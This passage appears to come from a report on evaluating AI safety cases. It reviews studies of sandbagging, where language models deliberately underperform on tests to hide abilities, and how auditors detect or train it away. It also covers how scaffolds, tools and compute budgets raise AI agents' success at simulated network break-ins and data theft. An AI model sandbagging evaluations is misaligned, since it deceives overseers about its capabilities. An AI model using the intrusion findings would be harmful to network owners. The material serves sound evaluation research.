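Greenblatt and colleagues knew that their models were locked, but a tester in the field doesn't know whether a model is, and may waste effort on models with no hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, recreated that uncertainty in an exercise run by UK AISI with Anthropic and FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose. A blue team of the same size had to work out which ones did, and on which tests. The blue team thus had the job that a red team has before a deployment, finding out what a model can really do.

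Two of the five models, both versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, were sandbagging. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. One sandbagger, Cedar, held back on many kinds of task, while the other, Oak, held back only on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. The other three models, built on different base models, were benign. The tests covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, tic-tac-toe and 78 hacking challenges.

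The blue team first had 160 person-hours in which it was not allowed to train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly. Its report described Cedar as "the only model that should be deployed". The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models, and it judged two of the five correctly. The table gives its stated confidence that each model was sandbagging. A verdict counted as correct if this confidence was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

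| Model | What it was | Confidence without training access | Confidence with training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

Taylor and colleagues say the blue team probably exaggerated these figures to meet the thresholds, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But the team accused all three benign models and cleared Cedar, which is a bad failure by any threshold.

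Most of the errors in the first phase came from prompting. The blue team tried sixteen standing instructions and worked examples, looking for suspicious jumps in the scores. Cedar improved less than some benign models. Some benign models improved after instructions unrelated to the task, and different models responded to different prompts, so the team's benign reference model was a poor basis for comparison. Prompting did produce one good lead, an 8-point rise in Oak's score on the hacking challenges.

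Training worked far better. The blue team repeatedly trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem from the test. One such transcript was enough to restore full performance in both sandbagging models. For Oak, the researchers established this only after the game, because the blue team had run out of time to train on the hacking challenges.

Oak's score on those challenges rose by about 35 points, although its password had raised it by only 13. Cedar also ended up above its password score. The password score is therefore only a minimum for a model's ability, and the training may have improved the models as well as unlocking them. If so, the scores after training overstate the hidden ability, which makes an argument for inability more cautious.

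Training on a different task was much less reliable. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and by 41 points at tic-tac-toe. For Oak, a reasoning demonstration added 7 points on reasoning and nothing on hacking. Greenblatt and colleagues had also found that fine-tuning on subjects other than the locked ones did little to unlock a model. So if a model hides only one ability, testers may not recover it until they train on that ability. The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, but this recovered none of the hidden ability and lowered most scores.

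Two sandbaggers are a small sample, and they were not independent, since both came from the same base model. Even if they had been independent draws from a population of sandbagging models, two successes out of two would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a method that works on only 22% of that population (0.22 squared is about 0.05). Taylor and colleagues state that their game gives no statistical guarantees.

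### Removing underperformance without detecting it

Baobab was not sandbagging, but a single demonstration raised its score on the science questions by 10 points. The blue team continued to accuse it of sandbagging on that test. A single demonstration also raised the benign reference model's scores on some of the reasoning tasks by 10 points. Both gains came from ordinary under-elicitation, but they looked much like those of a sandbagging model.

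A tester who wants to detect sandbagging has to decide how large a gain from training is suspicious. A lower threshold catches more sandbagging models but also flags more honest ones. A tester who only wants to remove the underperformance doesn't need a threshold and can train every model and use the higher score. The blue team kept whichever stage of training gave the largest improvement on the test. This is sensible for finding a model's maximum ability, but it tends to inflate the gains of honest models too, which makes detection harder.

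The insurer's inability argument depends on the higher score, whatever the reason for the lower one, but detecting sandbagging is still worthwhile. In *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, its summary of the game, the UK AI Security Institute argues that sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour. A developer that trains away the underperformance on a hacking test without learning that the model was hiding something may trust the model's good behaviour in the copied office too much.

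Researchers can look for sandbagging without knowing a model's full ability by presenting the same questions in two ways. *Propensities Please* gave models data-analysis questions either alone or with a note describing them as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. A lower score with the note is evidence that a model is holding back. The comparison can't reveal a model that holds back in both conditions, which a model might do if it suspects a test even without the note.

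To check Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations and had another model grade them for sandbagging or refusals, a process it called lightweight, as quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*. Reading transcripts failed against Cedar, but Cedar is a harsh comparison because the red team had built it to escape notice. Taylor and colleagues think that today's models probably couldn't sandbag undetectably without special training, though they offer no strong assurance. Anthropic's check could plausibly catch a model that writes down its intention to do badly, but it is weak evidence about a model that never does. The commentary expresses doubt that developers can count on models continuing to reveal such intentions.

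### Interventions inside the model

Testers who have a model's weights can also try to switch off the suppression. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that adding random noise to the weights raised the scores of sandbagging models, including password-locked ones. The hope was that noise would disrupt the suppression before it damaged the hidden ability. Later results have been disappointing. When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after the game, the best noise level raised scores by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% where they weren't, and the difference was inconsistent.

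More precise edits can do better. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, compared a model's internal activity when it was answering honestly with its activity when it was sandbagging. They found the direction in which the two differed and, at a few selected layers, set the activity along that direction to its honest value. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the performance gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did, while adding noise failed on all eleven.

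This method is limited because it needs an honest state to copy. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues got one by supplying the password, but a tester who has the password doesn't need the method. A tester can instead use an honest prompt or a few honest examples, but then has to know that the model was doing its best on them. The method also failed on a tougher lock that reroutes the model's internal activity each time it runs.

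In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues tried to bring out hidden abilities without using the password. They treated a model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) as a network, and linked heads whose activity varied together. When they told models to sandbag, heads became less connected to the other heads in their group, in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the heads. They then switched off the heads that had lost the most connections, or trained small adjustments to those heads on a few correct answers.

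The table shows the accuracy they reached on two password-locked versions of a Mistral model.

| Method | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the weights | 15.6% | 15.5% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2% | 17.8% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% |
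| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |

Fine-tuning on a handful of demonstrations, the best method in the auditing game, did badly here. One likely reason is that these were multiple-choice questions, for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds of demonstrations. The simple prompting methods did about as well as the new one, whereas in the auditing game prompting had mostly misled the testers. The Mistral locks may have been weak against prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that results depend on the quality of both the lock and the elicitation, and that their own models were a poor test of prompting because they had made no special effort to make the models resist it. A developer can't assume that the ranking of methods on one set of planted models holds for another.

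Niyigaba and colleagues also needed a stand-in for honest behaviour, and they used the model's activity after they had written the opening words of its answer. This was reasonable because those words already unlocked much of the ability. The method might get little useful signal from a model that resisted such prompting. On the instruction-tuned model with a tougher lock, accuracy was only 25% with the opening words, 39% with the adjusted heads, and 29% to 34% with fine-tuning.

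Other experiments used models that were told to underperform, with no change to their weights. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 27% to 73%, but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Adjusting selected attention heads brought both models to about 70%. Full fine-tuning of the Qwen model gave an average accuracy of 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 points across five attempts, compared with about 1 point for adjusting heads. A red team that fine-tunes a model only once could therefore get an unlucky run and conclude that the model lacks the ability.

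### What carries over to data theft

Experiments on password-locked models provide no evidence about propensity, so they can't show whether the insurer's agent would send a record to the wrong address. They matter more for thefts that take skill, such as working through a corporate network to reach a protected database.

The auditing game included one test of that general type, the capture-the-flag challenges. The other tests mostly had short answers that a program could check. The evidence that training unlocks hacking ability comes mainly from Oak. A theft from a network might take dozens of steps, so it is hard to show a model how to carry one out, though it is still easy to check whether the records reached the outside address.

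Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains that training on good examples brings out a model's ability up to the level of the examples or the level at which the model can imitate them, whichever is lower. A model that still plays chess worse than grandmasters after training on their moves probably couldn't play at their level before, but one that matches them may have been better all along. Redwood Research adds that good examples are often impractical to obtain for long agent tasks.

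A theft from the copied office is particularly hard to demonstrate. If the red team has never got the customer records out, it has no successful theft to show. If it does find a way, the insurer will close the hole, and the demonstration will show a theft that no longer works. The red team could use a theft from another network, but that would be training on a different task, which worked for Cedar and failed for Oak. Oak's failures came after training on reasoning and programming, which are very different from hacking, whereas a demonstration from within the hacking test raised its score across the set. Training on a theft from one network may therefore carry over to another, but none of these experiments tested that.

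Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it does need a way to recognise success, which a theft provides, and an agent that occasionally succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues used 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in total. If a locked agent completed the theft once in 10,000 attempts, that would yield about three successes to learn from. It would also take up to 3.2 trillion tokens at 100 million per attempt, the largest budget in The Last Ones. Partial credit for each stage would give the agent more to learn from, though in the password-locked experiments graded rewards sped up learning somewhat without changing the overall results.

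OpenAI used this kind of training on a real model, gpt-oss, before releasing its weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model by reinforcement learning on capture-the-flag challenges to make it as good at hacking as they could. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" capability threshold for cybersecurity, and this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Such training is a much more serious attempt at elicitation than prompting alone. But gpt-oss had no planted ability, so Wallace and colleagues had no password score against which to measure how close the training had come to the model's limit.

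Long tasks also make failures harder to interpret. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) argues that testers should check whether a security agent reached the point where it needed the ability being tested. If an agent gets stuck on a login page, its failure doesn't show whether it could extract a database. In a short exam question, the model faces the problem immediately, so a wrong answer is at least an attempt to solve it.

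It may be hard to build a good planted model for this purpose. Taylor and colleagues left two benign models out of the hacking test because fine-tuning had lowered their scores by around ten points, which made it difficult to rule out hidden ability. Such damage would have more chances to show in an agent that has to use tools correctly over dozens of steps. Many outside testers also couldn't use the most successful method because it requires access to training, which the AI Security Institute notes they don't always have.

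Greenblatt and colleagues caution mainly that planted locks may be easier to undo than natural ones. A password-locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas a model that hides an ability naturally might do so for reasons that depend on its situation in complicated ways. The researchers also note that their training made the hidden skill unusually prominent, which may have made it easier to recover by fine-tuning. In a toy experiment, they locked small models from the start of training instead of adding the lock afterwards. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data but could still be done with few examples. These experiments did not test what better tools could add to an agent's ability, which researchers have measured separately in simulated networks.

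Planted models could also mislead in the other direction. In their commentary *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, Taylor and Bloom point out that the red team trained its models to underperform without having to reason about it. A model that sandbagged for its own reasons would probably have to work out when and how to do so, and testers might notice this in its written reasoning. It might also adapt to resist elicitation. Natural sandbagging may therefore be easier to detect than the blue team's poor record suggests, but one-shot training may work less well against it than it did on the planted models. A developer who cites the success of that training as evidence about the insurer's agent would have to argue that whatever might be suppressing the agent's abilities is no harder to train away than a password lock.

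## The same model with better tools in simulated company networks

A model can fail to steal data because its tools are poor, even when it isn't hiding its abilities. Testers can measure how much the tools matter by running one model twice on the same networks and changing only the software around it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic did this with simulated company networks, and the two results differed by more than any ordinary safety margin would have covered.

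### Forty networks, two sets of tools

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called MHBench from 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers each. One copies the network of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that lost sensitive data from 48 databases in a 2017 breach. The agent starts outside the network and has to reach critical assets, which are data files to steal in ten of the networks and important computers to take full control of in the other 30. Most of MHBench therefore tests breaking in, which is only part of a data theft, though an intruder with full control of a computer can usually copy what is on it.

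The researchers gave each system five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network and scored the results in three ways. *Success* means that the agent acquired at least one critical asset in at least one trial. *Reliability* is the number of trials, out of five, in which it did so. *TotalAcquisition* is the share of the network's critical assets that it acquired across all the trials. Success is a generous measure, since stealing one database out of 48 in one trial out of five is enough. It still suits a safety argument, because losing even one database would matter to the insurance company.

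The researchers first looked for the best existing set-up by comparing several published systems with a simple one of their own on ten of the networks. In their system, the model works from a command line with a prompt they wrote with an expert at a leading AI company. Their system, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, did best. A competent red team in 2025 could reasonably have tested the model only this way.

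The simple set-up mostly failed. In the two networks where it got furthest, between 47% and 90% of its commands had nothing to do with the goal, depending on the model and the network. Many of the relevant commands contained mistakes. The output of earlier commands also accumulated in the text the model had to read, which probably made it harder for the model to keep to a plan.

The researchers then built Incalmo, a toolkit in which the model decides in broad terms what to do next and conventional software carries out the step. Other programs record what the agent has found, and the model can look up these records. The table compares the two set-ups, both running Sonnet 4.

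| Result across 40 networks | Best earlier set-up | Incalmo |
|---|---|---|
| At least one critical asset acquired | 3 | 37 |
| Success in all five trials | 0 | 28 |
| At least half of the critical assets acquired | 0 | 21 |
| All critical assets acquired | 0 | 9 |

Successful attacks with the toolkit took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15 in model fees. The longest attack exfiltrated the data from all 48 databases in the Equifax simulation.

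Smaller models also did well with the toolkit. The researchers ran ten models from three companies on the ten original networks, and each model succeeded in six to nine networks when it had the toolkit. Together, the small models succeeded in nine networks with the toolkit, while larger models without it succeeded in two. In the Equifax simulation, Sonnet 4 extracted only one file without the toolkit, while Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, used the toolkit to extract the data from every database.

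### What 3 out of 40 would have shown

Sonnet 4 succeeded in 3 of 40 networks (7.5%) with the earlier set-up and in 92.5% with better tools. If the networks were independent draws from all those a thief might attack, the exact 95% confidence interval for the earlier result would run from about 2% to about 20%. A developer who had tested only the earlier set-up could therefore have reported in a safety case, with correct statistics, that the model would succeed in at most about a fifth of such networks.

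As with the 3/n limit, more runs would not have made up for weak tools. If the model had succeeded in 300 of 4,000 networks, the interval would have narrowed to roughly 7% to 8%, and its upper end would have been even further below what the model could do with better tools. The 40 networks were not really independent, because one algorithm generated 30 of them, but correcting for that would only allow for more luck in the choice of networks.

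A network counts as a success if any one trial succeeds, so more trials on each network might have turned a few failures into successes. But the earlier set-up failed all five trials in 37 networks, while Incalmo succeeded in all five trials in 28 networks.

A developer would have needed a safety margin of more than twelvefold to cover the jump from 7.5% to 92.5%. Partial credit would have helped little here, although it usually gives a developer a better starting point for a margin. When Singer and colleagues divided the attacks into smaller tasks, the earlier set-up completed only 1% to 30% of them, so a developer could reasonably have concluded that the model was far from completing an attack. The developer could also have mistaken the many irrelevant commands in the logs for poor planning, but the model planned well enough once it no longer had to write the commands itself.

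Even 37 out of 40 is a lower bound, because the researchers trace the three remaining failures to a weakness in the set-up that they think better software could fix. But nobody was defending these networks, and the attacks relied entirely on known flaws, so neither the 7.5% nor the 92.5% success rate is an estimate of how often an attack would succeed against a company that watches its network and promptly repairs known flaws.

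### From the toolkit to standard tools

An earlier round of the same research covered six models and ten networks. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that models with Incalmo had fully compromised five of the networks and partly compromised four, and that models without it had failed almost completely.

Three months later, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on nine networks from this research, without the toolkit because it judged that models had become more capable. The model had a command line and standard security-testing software. No model acquired a critical asset in five of the nine networks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) interprets those failures as a "critical gap" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to carry out mostly autonomous attacks, "significantly reducing the risk of catastrophic harm".

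Anthropic's safety argument appears to rely on tests that did not draw out the model's full ability. If the nine networks came from the original ten, as the system card implies, then older models with the toolkit had already compromised at least four of the five, fully or in part. Anthropic's conclusion is easier to defend as a claim about what Sonnet 4.5 could do by itself, and the company had other evidence for it, including hacking challenges and the opinions of red teamers. But an attacker has no reason to use the model without added tools. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that looser token limits, better scaffolding and repeated trials may already amount to a "sizable overhang", meaning ability that existing tests don't fully capture.

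In January 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quoted Anthropic's announcement that Sonnet 4.5 could now succeed on "a minority of the networks" without the toolkit, including the Equifax simulation. Anthropic's more detailed comparison reports that Sonnet 4.5 completed the Equifax simulation with standard tools in 2 of 5 trials, and made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on 5 of the 9 networks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had needed the toolkit to complete the Equifax simulation.

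Two successes in five trials show that the model can do the task, but five trials are too few to estimate precisely how often it succeeds. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 5% to 85%. If the true rate were 40%, a red team that ran only one trial would miss the ability 60% of the time.

How much data the model took is less clear. The announcement that Schneier quotes describes the theft of all the simulated personal information, while Anthropic's comparison lists "2+ database files" for Sonnet 4.5 and 48 for Sonnet 3.5 with the toolkit. Anthropic also cautions that the simulation had no active defences and that the flaw was well documented and dated from 2017. The model recognised it without looking anything up, so its success is weaker evidence about networks with lesser-known flaws.

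Sonnet 4.5 is no longer near the frontier, as the tests of Mythos Preview by UK AISI show.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

If stronger models performed at their best in any reasonable scaffold, red teams could worry less about elicitation as models improved. The Equifax result gives this idea some support. In a similar example from programming, a deliberately minimal scaffold reportedly scored about 74% on *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of software-repair tasks. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, takes this score as a sign that strong models need much less scaffolding for such tasks than most products provide, but it presents the idea as a hypothesis and does not test it with measurements of its own.

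Starace (2026) tested the idea directly in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* and found that it held only for easier tasks. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts planned for each. In the simplest scaffold, the model alternates between planning and acting. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. In the third, the model writes a complete plan before it starts.

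The table gives the difference between each model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out runs affected by a technical fault at Anthropic's end.

| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

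On the easier questions, the choice of scaffold mattered less for stronger Claude models. On the harder questions, the strongest Claude model gained the most from a better scaffold, scoring 56% with its worst and 84% with its best. A strong model may therefore need little help with tasks well within its ability but still gain a lot from help with tasks near its limit. Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern, since it could complete the Equifax simulation with standard tools but made no progress on five other networks. If a red team has tried a theft and failed, the task is more likely to be near the model's limit than well within it.

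The 28-point gap calls for some caution. Much of it may come from the tools rather than the scaffolds, because the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two, which shared a set of tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount. The difference matters to someone designing scaffolds, but a red team can underestimate what a model can do if either its scaffold or its tools are poor. The gap also falls to 14 points if the faulty runs count as wrong answers. Starace switched off the models' extended reasoning, and GAIA does not test hacking.

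No scaffold was best for every model. Planning everything in advance gave Gemini its best result on the harder questions, 86%, but Haiku scored only 23% on the easier ones that way. Starace suggests that testers run at least one alternative scaffold to see whether the score changes much. Even if it doesn't, a third scaffold might still do much better.

An agent's success can also depend on what testers tell it. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes tests of four models on 1,148 simulated network attacks. All four did substantially better when they knew which services to target and which public flaws those services had, though familiarity with the flaws may explain part of the gain. A dishonest employee of the insurance company might already know this, so a red team that withholds it is imitating an outsider. Success also fell by about ten percentage points between the smallest and largest versions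 of the networks, so a scaled-down copy of the office could make a theft look easier than it is.

### Testing the toolkit as well as the model

A developer could object that 37 out of 40 is mostly due to Incalmo, and the researchers' own experiments partly support this. When they replaced the toolkit's broad commands with 19 narrower ones, all ten models failed in all ten networks. When Sonnet 3.5 had to carry out every step as well as plan the attack, it failed in all three networks tested, although the researchers allowed it only ten interactions per step. Models of very different sizes also did about equally well with the toolkit, which suggests that the choice of model mattered less than the tools.

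Anthropic adds that the researchers built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and that an attacker would need new tools to threaten real networks. The 92.5% figure is therefore probably too high for a network that the toolkit's designers had never considered, such as the insurance company's.

The model's contribution is harder to measure. Caldera, a conventional attack program with more than 1,000 actions and no language model, failed on the same ten networks, so a large library of actions is not enough without good planning. But Caldera's tools differ from Incalmo's, so a cleaner test would keep Incalmo's tools and replace the model with a simple script.

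The usual reply to the objection is that attackers can use toolkits too. Singer and colleagues released theirs publicly, so an attacker would not have to build one from scratch. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about capability that doesn't state how testers elicited it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". The lower figure, three out of 40, is likewise a result for Sonnet 4 with a command line and a particular prompt, and using simpler tools does not bring it any closer to the model's true ability.

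The relevant result for the insurer depends, as before, on who controls the scaffold. The lower figure would greatly understate what a criminal who rents the model could do, while a test with Incalmo would greatly overstate what an outsider could do by hijacking the insurer's agent.

The objection does support a different argument for release. If Haiku 3.5 with the toolkit can already do most of what Sonnet 4 can, withholding Sonnet 4 may not make anyone much safer. A developer can argue this instead of arguing inability, but it would need evidence about the other models that criminals can get to show that the release adds little to an existing danger.

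### What $36 can buy

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) avoided the toolkit objection by having an agent improve without outside knowledge or help from a stronger model. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model with public weights, and capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. With one attempt at each, the agent solved 58% of the 36 challenges kept for testing. They then asked how much an attacker could improve the agent with eight hours of computing on one H100, a high-end AI chip, which would cost less than $36.

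The study tested five ways an attacker could improve the agent: letting it make several attempts, letting it take more steps in each attempt, having the model revise its own instructions after a failure, training the model on its own successful attempts, and having the model redesign its scaffold. Revising the instructions worked best and raised the score by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%. Training on only 33 successful attempts still helped on new challenges, though too much training made the agent's attempts less varied.

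Part of the improvement comes from a change in what counts as success. The 58% is for one attempt, but in the best result a challenge counts as solved if any of several attempts works. That is fair if the attacker can start again after each failure. Wei and colleagues distinguish such cases from attacks where a failure has lasting effects, such as a locked account. They found smaller gains from a small budget when the agent had only one chance.

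A theft from a live company network is closer to the second case. But a thief may be able to build a copy of the network and practise on it before making the single attempt on the real one. The improvement then happens before the victim's security staff have anything to notice. Wei and colleagues expect this preparation to take more work than trying again, because the attacker has to assemble practice tasks and check that the changes work.

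Evaluators have seldom tested for any of this. Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations of hacking agents, including OpenAI's for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Several allowed repeated attempts, but none had the model revise its instructions, train on its own successes or redesign its scaffold. Wei and colleagues want testers to at least keep increasing the number of attempts and steps until the results stop improving, and to publish evidence of that plateau.

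That would clearly improve on choosing a number of attempts in advance. It would not have been enough for Sonnet 4 on MHBench, where the results with a command line might have levelled off far below those with the toolkit. Wei and colleagues encountered the same problem on a smaller scale. Giving the agent more steps helped less and less, partly because it often got stuck repeating one command, a fault that a better scaffold might correct.

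## The same model with a larger compute budget

An attacker who can't build a toolkit can still pay for more computing time, and newer models keep improving with more compute over a much wider range of budgets than the small model that Wei and colleagues tested. The clearest evidence comes from The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test hacking ability.

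The network has about 20 computers divided into four subnets, and The Decoder notes that the agent starts with no login details. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. According to TechInformed, the last of the 32 steps is stealing the data, and the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge. An agent that completes an average of 16 steps has therefore probably done less than half of the work.

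### Results on The Last Ones

In April 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at the range, with up to 100 million tokens each. The model completed the range in three attempts and was the first to do so, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The table adds results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model.

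| Model | Reported | Attempts completed | Average steps (of 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

By July, four models with private weights had completed the range. The best two completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps.

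Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed only about half of the steps on average, but it completed the whole theft once. If its true success rate is 10%, a red team that gave it five attempts would have a 59% chance of seeing no theft. AISI had given some earlier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, only five attempts at the full budget.

The two Mythos Preview results came from the same model, a month apart. AISI concludes that capability can jump without a new release, because later versions of one model can change the estimate. The scores on The Last Ones alone are weak evidence for this. If both checkpoints had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least as wide as three against six about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5's score also moved, from 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 of 10 in May, but that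 change is too small to be meaningful. However, the newer Mythos checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in three of ten attempts, while the first checkpoint never completed it. Together with the scores on The Last Ones, this makes a real improvement likely.

A safety case that cited the April tests would therefore have described a model that Anthropic had already improved. If a developer updates the model behind the insurance company's agent, the old red-team result may not apply to the new version, even if the product's name stays the same. The safety case has to specify which checkpoint the red team tested, and someone has to decide how large a change requires a new test.

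### What a small budget hides

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no tested model completed The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. If a developer had run the first Mythos checkpoint 300 times with 10 million tokens each, every run would probably have failed, based on AISI's evidence. The rule of three would then have put the success rate at that budget below 1%. The same three billion tokens would have been enough for 30 runs of 100 million each, and at the rate AISI observed, about nine would have ended in a theft.

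Developers can afford the longer runs. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so 30 runs would cost about $2,550. A criminal can also afford $85, so a developer who caps its test runs far below that amount should explain why an attacker would stop at the same limit.

AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, had already found the same pattern in shorter hacking tasks, where they gave models up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores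 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, or a little over five points per doubling. The larger budget could put the model above a risk threshold that it had seemed to be well below. Testers also have to double their spending for each further five points, so they will be tempted to stop early.

Irregular suggests measuring the cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI and Irregular found that this cost is high when the budget is small, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. A sensible attacker would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success. A red team that tests only smaller budgets will make the theft look harder and more expensive than it is.

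As with the tools, the right compute budget for a test depends on the attacker. A red team imitating an outsider who hijacks the insurer's agent should use the same amount of compute that the insurer allows the agent for one email. It should also consider what several emails could achieve together if the agent keeps files or notes between them.

### Curves that are still rising

In June 2026, AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* extended the work to seven benchmarks and up to 12 models. The main experiment covered six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The paper also included earlier data from The Last Ones and from 71 capture-the-flag challenges.

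As in the runs on The Last Ones, the researchers gave the models larger budgets and condensed earlier text. They also let the models submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the main experiment's runs, the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct. In the other half, it received only confirmation that the system had saved its answer.

The researchers then plotted performance against tokens used. For a test that an agent either passes or fails, the curve shows the share of runs that have succeeded by each point:

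S(t) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of runs, sᵢ is the final score of run i, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the run had used when it reached that score. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) equals one if the run reached that score within t tokens and zero otherwise. For The Last Ones, the curve shows the average share of the 32 steps.

The researchers used the last doubling of the budget to judge whether a curve had levelled off. They divided the gain over that doubling by log₁₀ 2 to get the gain per tenfold increase, and called anything below one percentage point a plateau. A model that completes 60% of the steps with 50 million tokens and 63% with 100 million is gaining about ten points per tenfold increase. Its score at 100 million is only a lower bound, since it was still improving when the test stopped.

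All ten models tested on the capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and the newer Mythos checkpoint at a high one. AISI reported in April that the first Mythos checkpoint was still improving at the limit, and in May it still expected larger budgets to help recent models in particular. It is therefore uncertain whether Mythos Preview's average number of steps levels off as the budget grows.

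Even a flat curve, like Sonnet 4.5's, applies only to the tools used in the test. The researchers accept that another scaffold or another way of spending the tokens might have shifted the plateaus they observed.

In the main experiment, the benefit of a larger budget depended heavily on the benchmark. Going beyond the usual published budget added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, which tests expert-level mathematics, and about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. These gains varied widely between models. The other three benchmarks, two in software engineering and one in medicine, gained 1.3 points or less, although the software engineering benchmarks already had large usual budgets. The researchers suggest that extra tokens help most when a model can search, use tools and check its own work. Hacking allows all three, so a developer can't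 use the flat results in medicine to argue that 10 million tokens are enough for a test of data theft.

Letting the model answer repeatedly raised its scores on all five benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and 9 when it didn't. The agent in the hacking tests also learned whether it had succeeded. This feedback is fairly realistic for a theft, because the thief can usually see whether the records have arrived, but unlimited retries are less realistic on a live network.

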